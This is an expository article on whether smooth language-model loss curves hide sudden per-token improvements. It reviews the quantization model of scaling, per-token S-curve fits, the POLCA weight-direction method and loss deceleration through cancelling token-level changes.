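A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether individual tokens improve gradually or suddenly, because any falling curve can be an average of sudden drops at different times. If 10% of the total fall in loss happens between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, every token might improve a little during that time, or a tenth of the tokens might make their whole improvement then, each in a single drop, while the others stay the same. Both produce the same average. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at individual tokens, or at the effect of moving the weights in particular directions.

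### How steps add up to a smooth curve

The quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), describes how this could work. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. The model learns the most frequently used skills first, and the kth most common skill helps with a share of tokens equal to

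p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. If learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, a model with n skills has an average loss of about

L_n = a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain why language models' loss follows power laws as developers add parameters or data, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In their model, the part of the loss above a follows a power law, so learning ten times as many skills divides it by 10^α.

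For example, let α = 1, b = 3 nats and a = 1 nat. Suppose also that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the model can use it, and that the first skill takes 100 steps to learn.

| Skills learned | Average loss | Drop from the next skill | Step at which the model learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.22 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.30 | 400 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.010 | 12,100 |
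| 100 | 1.01 | 0.00012 | 1,020,100 |

Every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats, but only the first few drops would be visible in the average loss. Even those might be hard to see in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across Pythia models of different sizes. With that exponent, the most common skill would help with only 8% of tokens, and the hundredth most common with 0.05%.

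They tested the idea on 500 versions of the sparse parity task, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100. Some versions appeared much more often than others in the training data. The loss on each version reached a plateau and then dropped, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this smoothing effect in a similar experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop on a single task.

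### Tokens that need several skills

These tasks fit the model by design, since each example needs exactly one skill. Natural text fits it less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of different-sized Pythia models on about 10 million tokens, they found that the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, while the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They call the first type monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many.

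In a task from Minniti and colleagues that combines two skills, the answer is 0 if two parities are both 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that can compute neither parity can do no better than predict 1 with probability three quarters, which gives a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute one parity, it can get the answer whenever that parity is 0. When that parity is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is half a bit. In their experiment, the loss on one such task levelled off near half a bit, then fell again when the network learned the other parity.

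The loss curve for a token that needs dozens of skills could therefore be almost smooth. This makes the quantization model hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute a sudden drop to one skill and a gradual decline to many. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to assume learning is gradual. They also note that the losses on individual tokens in Pythia do not fall into two separate groups, as they would if each token were either solved or unsolved.

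"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tried to find actual skills by grouping 10,000 tokens by the direction of their gradients. One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. When the groups were ranked from largest to smallest, their sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. This is consistent with the model, but it isn't a strong test because the uncertainty in the exponent was at least 0.2.

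*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training time. In the earlier example, the loss in excess of a would fall as n^(−1) with the number of skills but only as t^(−1/2) with the number of steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts the same exponent for model size and training time, which seems closer to published results. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the original model to cases where the number of parameters and the amount of unique text both limit how many skills a language model can learn.

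*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent, and that the groups it finds often do not correspond to skills people can interpret. Minniti and colleagues address the first problem by adding prerequisites. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to

κ/p

where p is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is its difficulty given the skills the network already has. A rare skill can then come before a common one if the network has already learned most of its parts. They have not yet tested this version on natural language.

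A power law does not require discrete skills at all. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for the amount of training data from two properties of text:

α_D = γ/(2β)

γ describes how quickly the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The formula is compatible with sudden learning but doesn't require it, so a power law in the loss is not evidence of sudden learning.

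### Sudden changes on single tokens

More direct evidence comes from tracking the loss on individual tokens through training. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times, varying the starting weights and the order of the training text. In each run, they recorded the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text at 222 checkpoints. Many of the tokens' loss curves contain sudden drops, and some contain sudden rises.

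The changes often recur across runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Part of this similarity must arise because some tokens are harder to predict than others, since the comparison includes the height of the curves as well as their shape. But a token's curves also have similar peaks and dips across runs.

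A sudden change that recurs in this way cannot be due to the particular text the model has just trained on, since each run used a different order. Chang and colleagues conclude that some things become learnable only after the model has learned others. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled those based on single-token frequencies, and then those based on pairs and longer sequences, in order of length. Small transformers went through similar stages on the Markov tasks, but with visible plateaus in the loss.

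However, Chang and colleagues describe the later part of training as a gradual refinement of predictions for rare sequences. They also fitted their curves against the logarithm of training time, which can make a long decline late in training look like a step.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested whether such changes could add up to the overall curve in larger models. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-curve to the loss on each validation token,

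ℓ(t) = ℓ_after + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Δ is the size of the drop, λ its steepness and τ the time of its midpoint. Many tokens have an early midpoint and progressively fewer have a later one. On average, tokens in books and ordinary web text came before those in code, and common tokens before rare ones.

They then gave every token the same average drop in loss, shifted to the midpoint of that token's own drop. This was enough to reproduce how fast the overall loss fell over time. The smooth curve therefore depends mainly on when tokens improve, and much less on how the shape of the improvement differs between tokens.

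But this does not show that the improvements are sudden. An S-curve takes 4.4/λ units of time to get from 10% to 90% of the way down, and λ can be arbitrarily small, so an S-curve can also fit a slow decline. Wang and colleagues show many examples with a clear drop between two plateaus, but they selected the largest set of examples for having a strong signal. A fairer test would compare the S-curve with a gradual curve on every token and report how often each fits better.

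They also used the midpoints to choose training data. Giving more weight to passages with many tokens expected to improve between steps 2,000 and 3,800 made the validation loss fall 11% faster. A later version instead predicted each passage's loss with a smooth power law, and the speed-up was about 12%. So knowing when to train on a passage is useful whether or not its tokens improve in steps.

### Separating the loss by weight direction

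Loss curves for single tokens cannot separate skills that improve predictions of the same token at different times. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) try to separate them with a three-step method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

1. Choose directions in the space of weights. At regular intervals during training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they have already chosen.
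2. Divide up each token's change in loss. For a token x and weights θ, the change between two checkpoints is approximately

   L(x; θ_{t+1}) − L(x; θ_t) ≈ Σ_b ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

The sum runs over the chosen directions b. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. If the slope is −3 and the weights moved by 0.02, this movement lowered the token's loss by about 0.06 nats. Adding up these changes over training gives one curve per token and direction.
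3. Cluster the curves separately for each direction. This groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along that direction, and a token can belong to different clusters for different directions.

The approximation leaves out a small correction for curvature that the full method includes. It also leaves out any movement outside the chosen directions, which number at most 50 in a space with millions of dimensions.

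Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer to add three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the model must carry a 1 into the tens and the thousands. They recorded the loss on 5,000 output digits. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits by position, and carries made up at most 51% of any cluster. Clustering with POLCA produced one cluster that was 97% carries.

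They call a change a hidden breakthrough if it begins after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened. They date the change using the BERT study's formula for greatest acceleration.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Changes due to individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
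| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The comparison with random directions is an important check because clustering should have found many late breakthroughs there too if it created them out of noise. But random directions were almost as good at finding carries, so a cluster can correspond to a recognisable skill without showing a late breakthrough. The formula also assigns a breakthrough time to smooth curves, so the 36% shows that many clusters change fastest late in training, but not how suddenly they change.

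In the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. For 22 of the remaining 26, they could describe at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained commas after parenthetical phrases, and another contained nouns in apposition, as in "Air Force Instruction 36-2406: Officer and Enlisted Evaluation". In some of these clusters, the loss along a direction drops suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stays smooth. When they clustered the ordinary loss instead, they found only padding and the continuation of nouns split into several tokens.

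The method favours finding drops in a few ways. For each direction, the researchers discarded every token whose loss rose along it, about half of the tokens on average. They chose the cluster labels after looking at typical examples, and the automatic labels can only describe parts of speech. The 22 directions show that tokens with similar grammar often improve along the same direction, but not that the model learned each construction suddenly.

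The English run was also short, at about 115 million tokens. By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should start to form at about 50 million tokens for its batch and context size. The experiment therefore covers only the beginning of the long smooth stretch after the induction bump.

### When improvements cancel out

Along one direction in the English model, the loss on appositions falls when the loss on similar phrases that are not appositions rises, and vice versa. An average loss can therefore hide large changes that cancel out, as well as changes that are small or spread over time.

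Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, use such cancellation to explain an abrupt slowdown that they call loss deceleration. When both axes are logarithmic, a language model's loss curve looks like two straight lines, with a much shallower slope after the break. If the break comes at step t_d, when the loss is L_d, the loss at a later step T is approximately

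L_T = L_d · (t_d/T)^r

where r is the steepness of the second line.

| Model | Step of the break | Loss at the break (nats) | r | Fall in loss each time training doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 0.9% |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 3.6% |

To measure cancellation, they compare the net change in loss with the total size of the changes on individual tokens,

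D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

where Δℓᵢ is the change on token i. If two tokens improve by 0.5 nats each and two others get worse by 0.4 nats each, the net change is 0.2 nats out of a total of 1.8, and D is 0.89. The average loss changes by M·(1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes.

During deceleration, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would make progress 1.5 times slower, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would make it 10 times slower. The changes on individual tokens became a third smaller, but most of the slowdown came from cancellation, as some tokens improved at the expense of others. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning and attribute it to gradients that pull the weights in opposite directions.

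The calculation shows how progress was lost, but not why the gradients came into conflict. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel exactly, so growing conflict could also be a result of the model approaching the lowest loss it can reach. Mircea and colleagues did not test their explanation by reducing the conflict during training.

Loss deceleration complicates the idea of hidden steps in two ways. First, it is an abrupt change in the loss curve that marks a slowdown rather than a new ability. Second, in the quantization model each new skill only lowers the loss, but measurements of loss deceleration show the loss rising on many tokens while the average falls. A sudden drop on one token may therefore be linked to higher loss on other tokens, or be a recovery from an earlier rise on the same token. Among tokens that Chang and colleagues' models eventually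 predicted well but had partly forgotten during training, 92% had a sudden rise in loss from which the model later recovered.

### Telling small steps from gradual improvement

Michaud and colleagues suggest training models with several random seeds to check whether an apparently sudden drop in loss on a token is real or just noise. The spread of losses across runs would be more informative than their average, because sudden drops at different times in different runs also average out to a smooth curve.

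Suppose the loss on a token falls from 4 nats to 1, and the average over 100 runs is 2.5 nats at step 50,000. If the model learns the token gradually, most runs should be near 2.5. If it learns the token suddenly but at a different time in each run, about half the runs should be near 4 and half near 1, with few in between. The checkpoints would have to be close enough together to show how long each drop lasts.

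Researchers could apply the same test to POLCA's curves for tokens that need several skills, by forming the clusters in one run and following the same tokens in new runs. If the tokens in a cluster share a skill, their losses should drop together again, though perhaps at a different step. Losses in clusters that came from noise, or from searching for drops, would not drop together again. If the drops did recur, researchers could test whether movement along the relevant direction causes them by preventing the weights from moving along it during training.
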